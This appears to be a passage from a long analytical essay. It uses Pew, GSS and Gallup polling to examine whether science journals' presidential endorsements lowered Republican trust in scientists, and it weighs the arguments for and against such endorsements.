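Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021, and it has barely recovered. The journals published their editorials on Trump and Biden during those months, and the editorials may have contributed a little to the fall. But most of the fall came after the election, and Republicans lost at least as much confidence in school principals, who had not endorsed a candidate. No pollster seems to have measured how many voters heard of any of the editorials.

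### What the polls recorded

The best series for this purpose comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table gives the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The figures up to 2024 are from *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024), and the latest are from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Pew Research Center, January 2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

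| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 91% | 82% | 9 |
| April 2020 | 87% | 91% | 85% | 6 |
| November 2020 | 84% | 91% | 77% | 14 |
| December 2021 | 77% | 90% | 63% | 27 |
| September 2022 | 77% | 89% | 63% | 26 |
| October 2023 | 73% | 86% | 61% | 25 |
| October 2024 | 76% | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| October 2025 | 77% | 90% | 65% | 25 |

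Republicans' confidence in scientists has fallen but not collapsed, and nearly two thirds still have at least a fair amount. *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Other Groups Declines* (Kennedy, Tyson and Funk, 2022) reports that the share of Republicans with "a great deal" of confidence fell from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in December 2021. Tyson and Kennedy report that strong confidence among Democrats fell from a peak of 55% in November 2020 to 40% four years later.

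The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, sets a stricter standard for confidence. Respondents count as confident only if they say they have "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community, rather than "only some" or "hardly any". *Confidence in science fell in 2022 while political divides persisted, poll shows* (Burakoff, 2023) reports that the confident share of Republicans fell from 45% in 2018 to 22% in 2022, while the share of Democrats slipped from 55% to 53%.

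Democrats' confidence rose temporarily in between. In NORC's 2021 survey, which began in December 2020, just after the election, 64% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence, against 34% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans’ trust in science now deeply polarized, poll shows* (2022) called this the widest gap in nearly five decades of the survey. Its 2018 figures (51% and 42%) differ slightly from Burakoff's, so the changes don't match exactly. NORC also had to change its methods for the 2021 survey because of the pandemic. Still, a rise of about 13 points among Democrats is too large to ignore. The editorials are a poor explanation for it, since the experiments found little or no gain in trust in scientists among Biden supporters and liberals. Jennifer Benz, who helps run the centre that analysed the data, suggested to Burakoff that Democrats had rallied around vaccines and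 other measures against Covid.

Gallup, a polling company, has less data on confidence in science. Its *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* reports that science ranked behind only small business and the military in June 2025, with 61% of Americans confident in it. But Gallup had not asked about science in 2024, and science is missing from the list in its *June Wave 1* (2026). The closest items on that list are higher education, in which 50% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans were confident, and the medical system, where the parties hardly differed (26% and 30%). Overall confidence in the medical system fell from 51% in June 2020 to 28% in June 2026.

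A poll by Research!America (2026), a group that lobbies for medical research, found 83% of adults confident that scientists act in their best interest, five points more than a year earlier and the highest share since 2020. But Pew found no such rise between October 2024 and October 2025. The two organizations word the question and recruit respondents differently. Pew's series is safer to rely on because it has a published method and reports results by party.

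### A gap that opened before the editorials

In the 1970s Republicans trusted scientists slightly more than Democrats did. This reversed some time in the first decade of this century. *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature in *Nature* (Pearson, 2026), dates the divide to between 2005 and 2010, and *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, puts the reversal at about 2008. *Nature* published its first, hypothetical vote for Obama in October 2008, but few Republicans can have read it, and the timing alone does not show that it caused the reversal.

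Among people who call themselves conservative, the decline began even earlier. In 2012, the sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that conservatives had been losing confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s, while liberals and moderates had not. The preprint *The widening political divide over science* extends the data to 2024 and finds falling confidence among conservatives, Republicans and regular churchgoers, and now among moderates too. Syropoulos and colleagues also found that moderates lost trust when they read the journals' statements. The endorsements may therefore have contributed to the decline among moderates, but the pandemic may have as well.

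Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, offer an explanation for the long reversal that doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind about scientists. They find that women, Black Americans, rural and religious people, people without a college degree, and the working class have trusted scientists less for more than half a century. But some of these groups changed parties. Religious voters and voters without degrees moved towards the Republicans, while graduates and secular voters moved towards the Democrats.

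Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else trust scientists, and that neither figure ever changes. If graduates make up 60% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats, the share who trust scientists is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52% of Republicans, and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46% of Democrats.

If the parties then swap shares of graduates, so that graduates make up 30% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats, trust falls to 46% among Republicans and rises to 52% among Democrats. The gap reverses even though trust hasn't changed among either graduates or non-graduates. Readers can't tell this from a real loss of trust if a poll reports only party averages.

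Sorting of this kind fits a reversal over fifty years, but it can't account for a fall of 22 points in twenty months, because too few people change party in that time. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* covers the GSS from 1972 to 2022 and finds that trust has recently fallen among conservatives and risen among liberals, a split much larger than the fluctuations of earlier decades. Druckman himself told Pearson that sorting explains only part of the divide. Something around 2020 made many people who were already Republicans think less of scientists.

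Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats believe the party gap in trust is more than twice as wide as it is, because they greatly underestimate how much Republicans trust scientists. An editor who shares this mistake will think a journal has little Republican trust left to lose.

### Why the trend can't be pinned on the editorials

Pielke discusses the endorsements alongside national polls, in which the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in 2020 to 23% in 2023. He does not say how much of that fall the journals caused, and the polls cannot show this.

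The editorials, which appeared between May and October 2020, don't easily explain the timing of the fall in Republican confidence. Confidence fell by 8 points from April to late November of that year, and by another 14 in the following year, when the journals had no election to write about. An editorial might have a delayed effect if partisan media kept bringing it up, but the larger fall after the campaign points to something that was still going on in 2021, such as vaccination campaigns, mask rules or school closures.

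Confidence in other groups provides a rough control. Kennedy and colleagues found that Republicans' confidence in school principals, measured in the same way, fell by 27 points between April 2020 and December 2021, more than their confidence in scientists. Confidence in elected officials fell from 37% to 15%, although a change of president may partly explain this. Between 2020 and 2023, Pew recorded declines for all eight groups it asked about. Since principals lost that much trust without endorsing a candidate, scientists could have lost trust even if no journal had endorsed one.

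Britain provides a second comparison. Pearson reports that the share of people there who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026. *Nature* and *The Lancet* are British, but their editorials were about an American election, so they seem unlikely to have caused such a large fall in Britain.

These comparisons have a weakness. In the 2021 GSS, Benz found no similar party split over the other institutions in the survey, which suggests that science had become divisive in its own right. *Public opinion trends in American society* looks at a longer period and finds that Democrats now have more confidence than Republicans in education, medicine, the press and television as well as science, whereas in the 1970s the parties differed clearly only over big companies and trade unions. So science is one of several knowledge-based institutions that Republicans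 have turned away from. That is a narrower group than "all institutions", but most of its members have no connection with the editorials either. (Newspapers do endorse candidates, and have for generations.)

The endorsements and the fall in trust may share a cause, which is an even bigger obstacle to showing that one led to the other. The editors wrote as they did because Trump had attacked scientists and health agencies, and Republicans heard those attacks directly. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's programme on climate communication, told the Los Angeles Times that both parties' voters were following their leaders' cues. If so, trust would have fallen at the same time as the journals protested, even if no voter had read the protests.

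Researchers disagree about what else drove the fall. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from research rather than to the research, and that scientists hurt themselves in the pandemic by failing to warn that their conclusions might change. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology disputes a well-known theory by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who trace conservative distrust of science to distrust of government. It notes that Republicans' trust in government rises whenever a Republican is president, but their trust in science does not. It argues that people are wary of powerful institutions that seem indifferent to them, and that the pandemic made them feel how much they depended on such institutions.

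The most recent polls support the essay's objection to Oreskes and Conway. After Trump returned to office, Republicans became more confident in most of the institutions on Gallup's list, but Pew found that their confidence in scientists stayed flat.

### How many people heard, and for how long it mattered

The national effect of an editorial depends on how many people hear about it, how strongly they react, and how much of the reaction lasts. The experiments measure only how strongly people react.

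Zhang's spillover result gives a rough upper limit on how much the endorsement could have lowered Republicans' confidence in scientists. Suppose that every Republican in the country had read his message about the endorsement in 2020, lost about 0.15 SD of confidence, as his Trump supporters did, and never recovered. If people's underlying confidence follows a bell curve, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence would have dropped from 85% to about 81%. With a loss of 0.22 SD, near the top of Zhang's range of uncertainty, it would have dropped to about 79%. The share actually fell to 63%.

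The first estimate assumes that every Republican heard about the endorsements, which is implausible. If one in five did, the estimate shrinks to less than one point, which Pew could not detect. In October 2025 it put the question about scientists to 2,565 people, half its sample (Pew Research Center, 2026). Somewhat under half of them would have been Republicans or Republican leaners, and the margin of error for a group that size is over three points in either direction. An effect of one point would also be too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that was happening.

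The estimate could be too low because Zhang tested one editorial, while people in 2020 might have seen five or six, along with commentary designed to make them angry. It could also be too high because another editorial would have little effect on someone who had already decided that the journals were partisan.

The confidence questions that Pew, Gallup and NORC repeat from year to year don't measure what share of the public heard about the journals' endorsements. The closest measure is the control group's answers to Zhang's recall question, but he had already prompted those people to guess *Nature*'s choice, so a correct answer might not be a memory. A pollster could have measured the share in November 2020 by asking a national sample an open question about which scientific journals, if any, had taken a side, and including an invented journal to catch people who were guessing.

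News coverage is a weak substitute. It was wide for NEJM's editorial in 2020 and thin for the Nobel laureates' letter in 2012, but it doesn't show how many readers remember either one. Many people also get their science news elsewhere. Social media was the most common source of information about science in 53 of the 68 countries in a survey Pearson describes. A voter is more likely to have seen the editorial as a screenshot with a hostile caption than as the sober summary Zhang wrote.

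How long the effect lasts is just as uncertain. A survey at a single moment, such as Zhang's, can't show how trust changes afterward. Trust might return within a week as people forget, stay low, or fall further each time something reminds them of the endorsement. The experiments on the 2024 editorials don't resolve this, because they show only that new readers react in the same way to endorsements in a second election.

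Even in Zhang's control group, Trump supporters thought *Nature* more biased than Biden supporters did. Some of that gap may be left over from the real endorsement nine months earlier, or it may have been there all along. We can't tell which, because nobody had asked the same people before October 2020.

To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers would have to show the message to a random half of a panel and question everyone again after a week, a month and a year. Pew already has such a panel, whose members agree to take its surveys regularly. Asking the later questions in a separate survey that doesn't mention journals would also remove the suspicion that people had *Nature* in mind when they rated scientists.

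*Scientific American* had already endorsed Harris when Pew did its national survey in late October 2024. Republican confidence in scientists was 5 points higher than in the previous year, the first rise since the pandemic began, and it was about the same a year later. Confidence might have risen further without the 2024 editorials, so these figures don't rule out some harm, but they do count against the idea that each endorsement produces a large and lasting national loss of confidence.

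In 2019 and early 2020, 60% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues. That share fell to 48% by September 2022 and had recovered only to 51% by October 2024, according to Tyson and Kennedy. Among Republicans, 64% wanted scientists to establish the facts and stay out of such debates. Respondents were judging involvement in policy debates on scientific issues, which is much milder than telling people how to vote.

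### *Scientific American* after the Harris endorsement

On 14 November 2024, nine days after the election, Laura Helmuth announced that she was leaving *Scientific American*. On election night, in a series of posts on her personal account on the social network Bluesky, she had sworn at Trump's voters and called members of her own generation fascists. The posts spread quickly among conservatives. She deleted them, apologized, and wrote that they did not represent the magazine. Both Helmuth and the magazine's president said that leaving was her decision.

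The posts set off the demands for her to leave. The Harris endorsement had appeared weeks earlier, and no one had lost a job over it. But it may have weakened her position, because it was part of the case made by critics who already thought she had made the magazine too political, and who treated the posts as proof. This is conjecture, as neither she nor the company gave the endorsement as a reason for her departure.

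Her departure is also poor evidence of a change in policy, because an owner can dislike an editor's insults to half the electorate and still be content with a reasoned editorial. Her successors will first have to decide whether to endorse a presidential candidate in the 2028 election.

### The second Trump administration and the journals

In 2025, officials in the new administration put pressure on scientific journals in several ways. Retaliation is an obvious suspicion because some of the journals had opposed Trump, but the officials gave other reasons.

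Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, made the first move. On 14 April 2025 he wrote to the editor of *CHEST*, a journal for lung specialists, claiming that journals increasingly admitted to being "partisans in various scientific debates". He asked how the editors dealt with misinformation and competing viewpoints, and what influence their funders and advertisers had. NEJM and *Obstetrics & Gynecology* received similar letters. Even questions are alarming when they come from a prosecutor, and NEJM replied by defending its editorial independence and right to free expression. Martin left the post in May after failing to win enough Senate support to keep it.

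The letter was about scientific debates and commercial sponsorship and did not mention endorsements, although the word "partisans" could be read as a reference to the election editorials. The choice of journals doesn't fit retaliation well either. NEJM had urged voters in 2020 to remove the country's leaders, but *CHEST* and *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, which are not known for comparable editorials, were treated the same way.

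In late May 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said on a podcast that government scientists would probably stop publishing in *The Lancet*, NEJM and *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and that his department would set up its own journals unless the three changed. He called them corrupt and accused them of serving the drug industry. *The Lancet* and NEJM had both published critical editorials in 2020, but *JAMA* had not, and Kennedy threatened it too. His complaint about drug companies is also much older than his alliance with Trump, and he ran for president himself in the 2024 campaign, first as a Democrat.

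By early July 2025, several federal agencies had ended subscriptions with Springer Nature, the owner of *Nature* and *Scientific American*. A spokesman for Kennedy's department said that taxpayers should not pay for unused subscriptions to "junk science". Accounts conflicted over how far the cuts went, including whether researchers at the National Institutes of Health had lost access.

Of all these measures, this one fits the retaliation theory best, since it hit the owner of the two publications that had endorsed most often. Yet Springer Nature also publishes some 3,000 other journals, nearly all of which have never commented on an election, and an agency that cancels a package loses them along with *Nature*. The stated reasons were cost and quality. Officials don't always give their real reasons, and someone in the administration may well have resented the editorials. Showing that resentment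 caused the cuts would require an internal document, a witness, or a pattern in which endorsing publishers lost contracts while otherwise similar publishers that hadn't endorsed anyone kept them.

Endorsements may also have a less direct effect. If they lower Republicans' trust in scientists, they make it politically easier for a Republican president to act against scientific institutions. Trump cited a significant five-year fall in public confidence that scientists act in the public's interest as a justification for a 2025 executive order on research standards. Pearson wrote in July 2026 that his administration was still using the idea that science is untrustworthy as one reason for cutting research budgets and extending political control over research. The order's examples of bad practice came from federal agencies, such as the CDC's guidance on reopening schools, and not from journals'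 opinion pages.

That argument holds only if the endorsements moved national opinion enough to matter, which the polls can't support. It would also have to explain why institutions that stayed out of elections fared no better. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the administration targeted the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health in its first months, though both are government agencies that cannot endorse anyone.

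## Whether journals should endorse: the arguments on each side

In March 2023, the week Zhang's study came out, *Nature*'s editors replied with "Should Nature endorse political candidates? Yes — when the occasion demands it" (vol. 615, no. 7953). They accepted Zhang's findings and said they would endorse candidates again.

The dispute that followed was only partly about Trump, since several opponents of endorsing shared the editors' view of him. In October 2020, Genevieve Kanter had written in *Science journal editors shouldn't contribute to politicizing science* that the journals' criticisms of his administration were accurate but that their advice to voters was "a grave error".

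### *Nature*'s answer to the experiment

The editors' main claim was that "inaction has costs, too". Josh Barro quotes their explanation in *Why Won't the Editors of Nature Follow the Data*. The editors again cited Trump's withdrawals from international agreements and bodies, and found it hard not to imagine the worst for public health, the climate and nuclear security had he stayed in office. They also said it is important to speak up when a candidate has a record of causing harm, openly dismisses facts, threatens scholars' autonomy and disdains cooperation.

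The strongest form of this argument is about risk. In October 2020 the editors believed that a second Trump term could do grave damage, and they had no experiment on journal endorsements to consult. If so much is at stake, even a small chance of influencing a close election may be worth some loss of reputation. But by 2023 they had such an experiment, so the argument is a better defense of their 2020 decision than of their promise to do the same again.

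In a public reply that The Washington Times (2023) quoted, Zhang rejected the claim about inaction, writing that a bad situation is not a consequence of someone's inaction "unless their action can materially change the situation". The logic is sound, because if Trump was equally likely to win with or without *Nature*'s editorial, the harm he might do was not a consequence of staying silent. Zhang added that his study suggested an endorsement could not change the situation. That is less certain, because he had not measured votes. Vinay Prasad, in *Nature-the science journal-endorsed Biden*, agreed with Zhang but warned that nobody had studied the effect on actual voting.

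Most critics objected that endorsements endanger public trust without changing minds. In Quillette's *The State of ‘Nature’* (2023), the philosopher Oliver Traldi argued that endorsements persuade nobody who is undecided and put public trust at risk, and that a decision with a downside and no benefit is a bad one. Tom Chivers wrote in Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) that the editors' complaints about Trump were justified, and that the loss of trust might have been worth it if they could show that they had changed some minds, but they had no such evidence. The political scientist Arthur Lupia weighed the same loss of confidence against the same lack of persuasion in *Political endorsements can affect scientific credibility* (2023), a commentary published in *Nature* itself. Matthew Yglesias called for "mindful posting" in *Nature's bad editorial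 is a small part of a bigger problem* (2023).

The editors conceded that endorsements "might not always win hearts and minds". Ronald Bailey argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that, if so, endorsements are only virtue signalling, meaning statements people make to look good. Barro guessed that the editors had endorsed Biden because it made them feel good.

Neither critic could know this, and it would not settle whether journals should endorse, because people can enjoy doing the right thing. But the concession matters because an editor who gives up the claim to persuade voters needs another reason for endorsing, and the 2023 editorial says little about that reason.

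### Whether elections are a science journal's business

Holden Thorp of *Science* defended *Nature*'s editors on social media. He wrote that telling scientists to stick to science "infantilizes" them, and that scientists who accept this advice concede that others can sideline them when policy is made. His argument has some merit, because a government that ignores evidence about a pandemic can do great harm, and scientists who only publish papers may have no influence on that government.

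Traldi answered that Thorp had conflated two situations, neither of which requires scientists to endorse a candidate. In the first, officials get the science wrong, and scientists can correct them without leaving their field. In the second, officials understand the science but choose a policy that scientists dislike, which leaves scientists in the same position as any other citizen whose side has lost an argument.

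Thorp soon added that *Science* does not endorse candidates and does not intend to. Barro took this as a sign that Thorp knew *Nature* was wrong. A simpler explanation is the tax rule for charities. In 2020, Times Higher Education's *Top US science journals risk reputations to battle Trump* gave that rule as the reason *Science* could not directly urge a vote against Trump.

Thorp's second argument was that the people who had lost trust "don't actually want science" but want information that they can use as they see fit. He gave the example of someone who accepts that climate change may be real but opposes regulating it, and called that position unacceptable. Prasad replied that research can describe the trade-offs between policies but can't determine which to accept. Prasad's argument is stronger. A person who accepts every finding about the climate and still opposes a regulation may be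 selfish or short-sighted, but hasn't made a scientific mistake. Thorp's example also shows why opposing partisans might worry about an editor's politics, since he treated a disagreement over policy as a rejection of science.

After *Scientific American* endorsed Harris, the science writer Philip Ball made a better case in The New European's *Critical mass*. He was answering Tom Nichols, who had written in *The Atlantic* that a science magazine should not take sides in an election. Nichols allowed that the editors could have presented the endorsement as science defending itself, but complained that they had instead written about health care, guns, abortion and the economy, which he treated as matters of values.

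Ball replied that these are also questions of fact. He said that international statistics bear on whether loose gun laws make people safer, and that restrictions on abortion often rest on false claims about biology and can endanger public health. He asked whether Nichols seriously believed that Trump accepted the facts about the climate and merely weighed them differently.

Ball is right that a candidate can be wrong about facts in any of these areas, and a science magazine is well placed to point that out. But an endorsement is a judgment of the whole candidate. To get from "this law would save lives" to "vote for Harris", a reader must also decide how to weigh those lives against liberty or cost, how likely Harris is to pass the law, and how it compares with everything else she would do. Scientific expertise helps show whether the law would save lives, but it helps much less with these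 other judgments.

The Harris endorsement also went well beyond disputes over evidence. A writer for the opinion site UnHerd pointed to its praise for larger tax deductions for new small businesses, a policy on which even economists would struggle to agree. The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Scientific American endorses Kamala Harris* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024), compared science magazines that take political positions to the conservative magazine *National Review* endorsing string theory. He said he would have objected just as much to an endorsement of Trump.

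Ball's second argument was against the cost-benefit case. He wrote that if *Nature* challenged Trump's denial of climate change, that too would alienate the American right and change few liberals' minds. The critics' reasoning would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion, he argued, that *Nature* should keep quiet about the climate as well.

There are two replies. The first is that the loss of trust is probably not the same in both cases. In the experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, a climate scientist lost little credibility by arguing for cuts in coal emissions, whereas *Nature* lost a great deal by endorsing Biden. The second reply would hold even if the losses were equal. A journal wants the public's trust so that people will believe what it publishes about subjects like the climate. Withholding unwelcome findings to protect that trust would defeat this purpose, but declining to endorse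 a candidate would not.

People who favour endorsements often add that science has always been political. Ball argued in a 2021 essay that nobody can remove politics from science, so the useful question is how to manage it. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, in *Science is political - and that's a bad thing* (2022), called the argument from inevitability "weirdly black-and-white". Politics can influence a piece of research a little or a lot, and being unable to reduce that influence to zero is no reason to increase it. The inevitability argument also doesn't help anyone decide about endorsements, because journals can choose not to endorse candidates even if governments will always fund research and voters will always argue about it.

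### If few voters hear of the editorial

A defender of endorsements might respond to the experiments by saying that hardly anyone outside science reads *Nature*'s editorials. Zhang showed the endorsement to every respondent in his treatment group, but in the real election most Trump supporters may never have heard of it, so the damage was probably slight.

The premise is plausible, but it affects the benefits as well as the costs. The calculation can be written as

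net benefit = *N* × (*v* × *V* − *t* × *T*).

Here *N* is the number of people who hear of the endorsement, *v* is the average number of votes it changes per person who hears of it, and *V* is the value of a changed vote. The average loss of trust per person is *t*, and *T* is the value of one unit of trust.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who hear of the endorsement switches to the journal's candidate, and that trust in the journal falls by an average of 0.37 SD, as in the earlier illustration of an evenly divided audience. If 100,000 people hear of it, the candidate gains 100 votes and the journal loses a total of 37,000 SDs of trust. The endorsement is then worthwhile only if one vote is worth more than 370 SDs of trust. This threshold is the same for any audience size, because both totals grow in proportion to the audience.

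So *N* changes the size of the result but not its sign. If the part in brackets is negative, as it must be when an endorsement changes no votes and lowers trust, a small audience reduces the harm but doesn't make the endorsement worthwhile. A defender also can't claim both that too few people noticed the editorial for it to do damage and that enough noticed for it to help defeat Trump. In 2020, Prasad asked which undecided voter reads *Nature*. Answering "none" gives a reason to ignore the endorsement but doesn't justify publishing it.

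Who hears can matter more than how many. The averages *v* and *t* depend on the audience, and Zhang found that Biden supporters' trust rose slightly. If 95% of the people who heard were Biden supporters, average trust in the editors' knowledge would rise by

0.95 × 0.108 − 0.05 × 0.845 = 0.06 SD.

If only loyal readers noticed the editorial, the journal could end up slightly better off. But those readers were going to vote for Biden anyway, so the endorsement would win him almost no votes. The journal also can't limit the news to its supporters, since its opponents have good reason to spread it.

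Taking a political side can affect a company differently from a journal. The Washington Times recalled that when the chief executive of Goya Foods praised Trump in 2020, people called for a boycott, but researchers at Cornell University found that sales rose. Regular customers stayed, and Republicans bought Goya products to show support. Goya's sales could rise even if only a minority of people bought more. But a journal that wants the whole public to believe it about vaccines can't make up for losing some people's trust by pleasing those who already agree with it.

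Some of the loss also falls on other scientists, who had no say in the decision. Zhang called this spillover an externality, the economists' term for harm that someone's choice does to others. An editor who counts only the journal's own reputation will make *t* too small. The spillover is the less certain of Zhang's main findings, but if it is real, a journal that is willing to lose credibility for its principles also reduces the credibility of other scientists.

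Endorsing could still be worth the risk for an editor who thinks one candidate would be a catastrophe and so sets *V* very high. Nobody has measured *v* in a real election, so it might be slightly above zero. However, *T* also depends on matters of life and death. The Trump supporters in Zhang's study became less likely to request *Nature*'s article on vaccines during a pandemic, and the harm to a few people who miss good medical advice could outweigh the benefit of a few votes. Without better evidence that endorsements win votes, the measured loss should count for more than a possible gain.

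### Duty and candour

The formula includes only effects on votes and trust. Some defenders of endorsements care instead about what they think a journal has a duty to do, regardless of those effects.

Ball's best example is from the 1930s, when *Nature*'s editors criticized Hitler's antisemitism, and Germany banned the journal in 1937. Ball remarks sarcastically that the editors' stance merely alienated Nazi scientists. Hardly anyone today thinks the editors should have kept quiet because they were unlikely to persuade Germans, so some criticism seems worth publishing even when it only makes enemies. Ball also argues that German academics did not effectively resist the Nazis because they considered themselves apolitical and felt no solidarity against the state.

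The example shows that votes and trust can't be all that matters, but not that a journal has a duty to endorse candidates. *Nature*'s editors were condemning what a government did, including to scientists, and were not advising anyone how to vote. Ball finds that German academics failed to resist the state and support one another, but a journal can do both without choosing between candidates. He would presumably answer that it makes little sense to wait for such abuses when an election may decide whether they happen. This argument has some force, but it depends on how close the danger is, and a journal's readers will disagree about that along party lines.

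A duty to speak can be added to the formula as a fixed benefit *D*, which does not depend on how many people hear:

net benefit = *N* × (*v* × *V* − *t* × *T*) + *D*.

In this case, a small audience does help. If *D* is worth 1,000 units and each person who hears of the endorsement subtracts 0.01 units, endorsing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 100,000 people hear of it. So the defence that few voters read *Nature* holds for an editor who endorses out of duty, though not for one who hopes to win votes. But it puts the editor in the odd position of publishing a warning about a national danger while hoping that few people notice it.

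Another argument for endorsing is candour. If a journal's editors have concluded that one candidate threatens research and public health, they could say nothing and keep the trust of that candidate's supporters, but some of that trust would depend on the supporters not knowing what the editors think. On this view, a journal has a duty to tell its readers where it stands, and readers who trust it less afterwards are better informed. The earlier example of Bayes' rule supports part of this argument, since a reader can reasonably trust a journal less after learning of its endorsement.

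People can reply that editors owe readers candour about what affects the journal's work. A surgeon doesn't deceive patients by keeping quiet about politics, because patients can judge the surgery without knowing how the surgeon votes. If editors' politics affect which papers they accept, readers need to know, but an endorsement is a poor way to tell them. The editors could instead publish how they handle papers on politically sensitive subjects, or invite outsiders to audit their decisions. If their politics don't affect their decisions, an endorsement may lead readers to believe wrongly that they do. Candour is therefore a good reason for editors not to lie about their views when asked, but a weaker reason to announce them before an election.

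### Solidarity with scientists, and the response of politicians

Some people defend political statements as a way of standing by colleagues under attack. *Scientists as political advocates* (2024), published in *Science* soon after the election, describes political targeting of scientists who produce data on biodiversity. It also describes school boards and state officials labeling climate change and vaccines "controversial" and removing them from approved teaching materials. Scientists facing such attacks may care a good deal about whether the leading journals speak up. Zhang asked the public about trust but did not ask scientists about morale, so we can't tell from his experiment whether the endorsement helped in this way.

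The journalist Katharine J. Wu warned in *The Atlantic* that scientists who hit back at the government risk confirming the story that science is a political project. Misha Angrist, in *Speak Out, Scientists*, objected to her describing a defence of science as retaliation. His objection is fair, because scientists protesting government cuts to their research did not start the conflict. But Wu was writing about how outsiders would see the protest, and they may see it as partisan even if it is justified.

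The organizers of the March for Science insisted that it was political but not partisan. Pielke cites a survey of 110 scientists who took part, of whom about 72% were Democrats and one was a Republican. An outsider could easily have mistaken the march for a party rally. A journal that wants to support colleagues can defend them by name, publish their censored work or pay for legal help without backing a candidate.

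Politicians may also react to an endorsement. The endorsed candidate might listen to scientists more after winning, although the arguments for endorsing include no evidence of this. The opponent might retaliate. The most instructive case is how *Scientific American* has been treated since 2025, because the magazine had twice endorsed Trump's opponent.

*The Fall of “Scientific American”* (Emmet Fraizer, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the magazine was publishing about 15 opinion pieces a month, many of them critical of Trump's attacks on research. After a May column headed "Science Tells Us the U.S. Is Heading toward a Dictatorship", managers told the opinion department to pause, and by March 2026 it seemed to have closed permanently. The right-wing site *Breitbart* had meanwhile published an article attacking Springer Nature, the magazine's owner, over its treatment of vaccine sceptics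 and over gender. Donald Trump Jr. shared the article and demanded an end to public money for "woke publishers".

The cuts to federal subscriptions that followed in June 2025 put up to $25 million in contracts at risk. *When defending science becomes bad for business* (Academic Renewal, 2026) reports that NASA and the Department of Energy confirmed cancellations, while the health department later said that scientists at the National Institutes of Health would keep their access. Fraizer writes that officials eventually reversed most of the cuts, but by then the company was nervous. In a recorded meeting, David Ewalt, who became *Scientific American*'s editor in chief in 2025, told his staff that he had asked editors to keep Trump's name out of headlines because executives were checking the website.

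Both sides can use this case. Opponents of endorsing can say that a publisher with government contracts has a lot to lose by making political enemies, and that the damage may spread to its ordinary reporting. But the attacks Fraizer describes were about vaccines, gender and criticism of the administration, and did not mention the endorsements. A magazine with the same coverage that had never endorsed anyone might have suffered just as much. Declining to endorse is therefore unlikely to protect a publication from a government that objects to its coverage.

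Some critics of endorsements fear a wider political reaction. Heterodox Academy, which promotes viewpoint diversity in universities, warns that scientific institutions that openly favour the progressive wing of the Democratic Party should not be surprised to lose public support. Such a loss could eventually cost scientists research money. The risk is a reason for caution, but the harm is unproven, since polls don't show that endorsements have noticeably changed national opinion.

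### A scientist's freedom and an institution's authority

Pielke opposes endorsements by journals but defends scientists' right to take sides. He writes about politics himself, and thinks academic freedom protects it. He thinks a journal is different because its authority comes from its claim to serve the whole public. If it uses that authority for one part of the public against another, the people it opposes will naturally question that authority. Chivers also thinks that individual scientists, as private citizens, may campaign for anyone they like, but that it is a problem when their institutions do so.

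Pielke adds that a scientist who posts about politics may gain followers, while much of the resulting loss of credibility falls on the profession. This is the same externality Zhang described, and it gives the leaders of institutions a reason to be more restrained than their members.

However, Pielke's best example doesn't fit this distinction well. As described earlier, Frank Press believed that the National Academy of Sciences could not credibly study President Reagan's missile shield after about 60% of its members had signed a petition against it. The members had signed as individuals, which Pielke says they are free to do, and the academy had taken no position. If Press was right, enough individual statements can damage an institution's credibility on an issue even when the institution has said nothing about it.

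The distinction still holds, but only as a matter of degree. Readers can infer little about the academy from one member's signature, but a lot from the signatures of most members. The academy also lost an opportunity to advise politicians who needed an independent assessment, which surveys of the public would not measure. That loss is greater for a body whose job is to advise governments than for a magazine, which can still report on a subject after taking a side.

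A later dispute involved the same difference. After the 2024 election, Marcia McNutt, the academy's president, wrote in "Science is neither red nor blue" that the academy was ready to advise the new administration. The biologist Zen Faulkes replied on the blog NeuroDojo (2024) that civil servants must work with whoever wins, but most scientists are not civil servants and have no obligation to support a new government. This is true of scientists, but McNutt was speaking for an institution that has advised governments of both parties, so both could be right about their own positions.

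In *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, Matthew Burgess proposes that scientific institutions may host scientists with strong public views, but should take no official position on contested questions of values "unrelated to their basic functioning". Under this rule, a journal could object when officials censor its authors or deny visas to its reviewers, but could not give an opinion on tax deductions for small businesses. The rule is harder to apply to a candidate whose programme threatens research itself. It seems to allow a journal to oppose that programme, but it is less clear whether the journal may oppose the candidate, because voters can't reject the programme without rejecting everything else the candidate offers.

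Byron Hyde's *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) argues that scientists should generally stay out of politics because getting involved reduces trust in science, though Hyde accepts that politicized science can still be objective. He makes an exception for rare cases where getting involved would benefit science more than the loss of trust would harm it. According to Bangor University's *New research argues that science shouldn't get involved in politics* (2026), the likelihood of achieving the benefit also matters, and the 2020 endorsements did not qualify as an exception because they were "unnecessary and ineffective".

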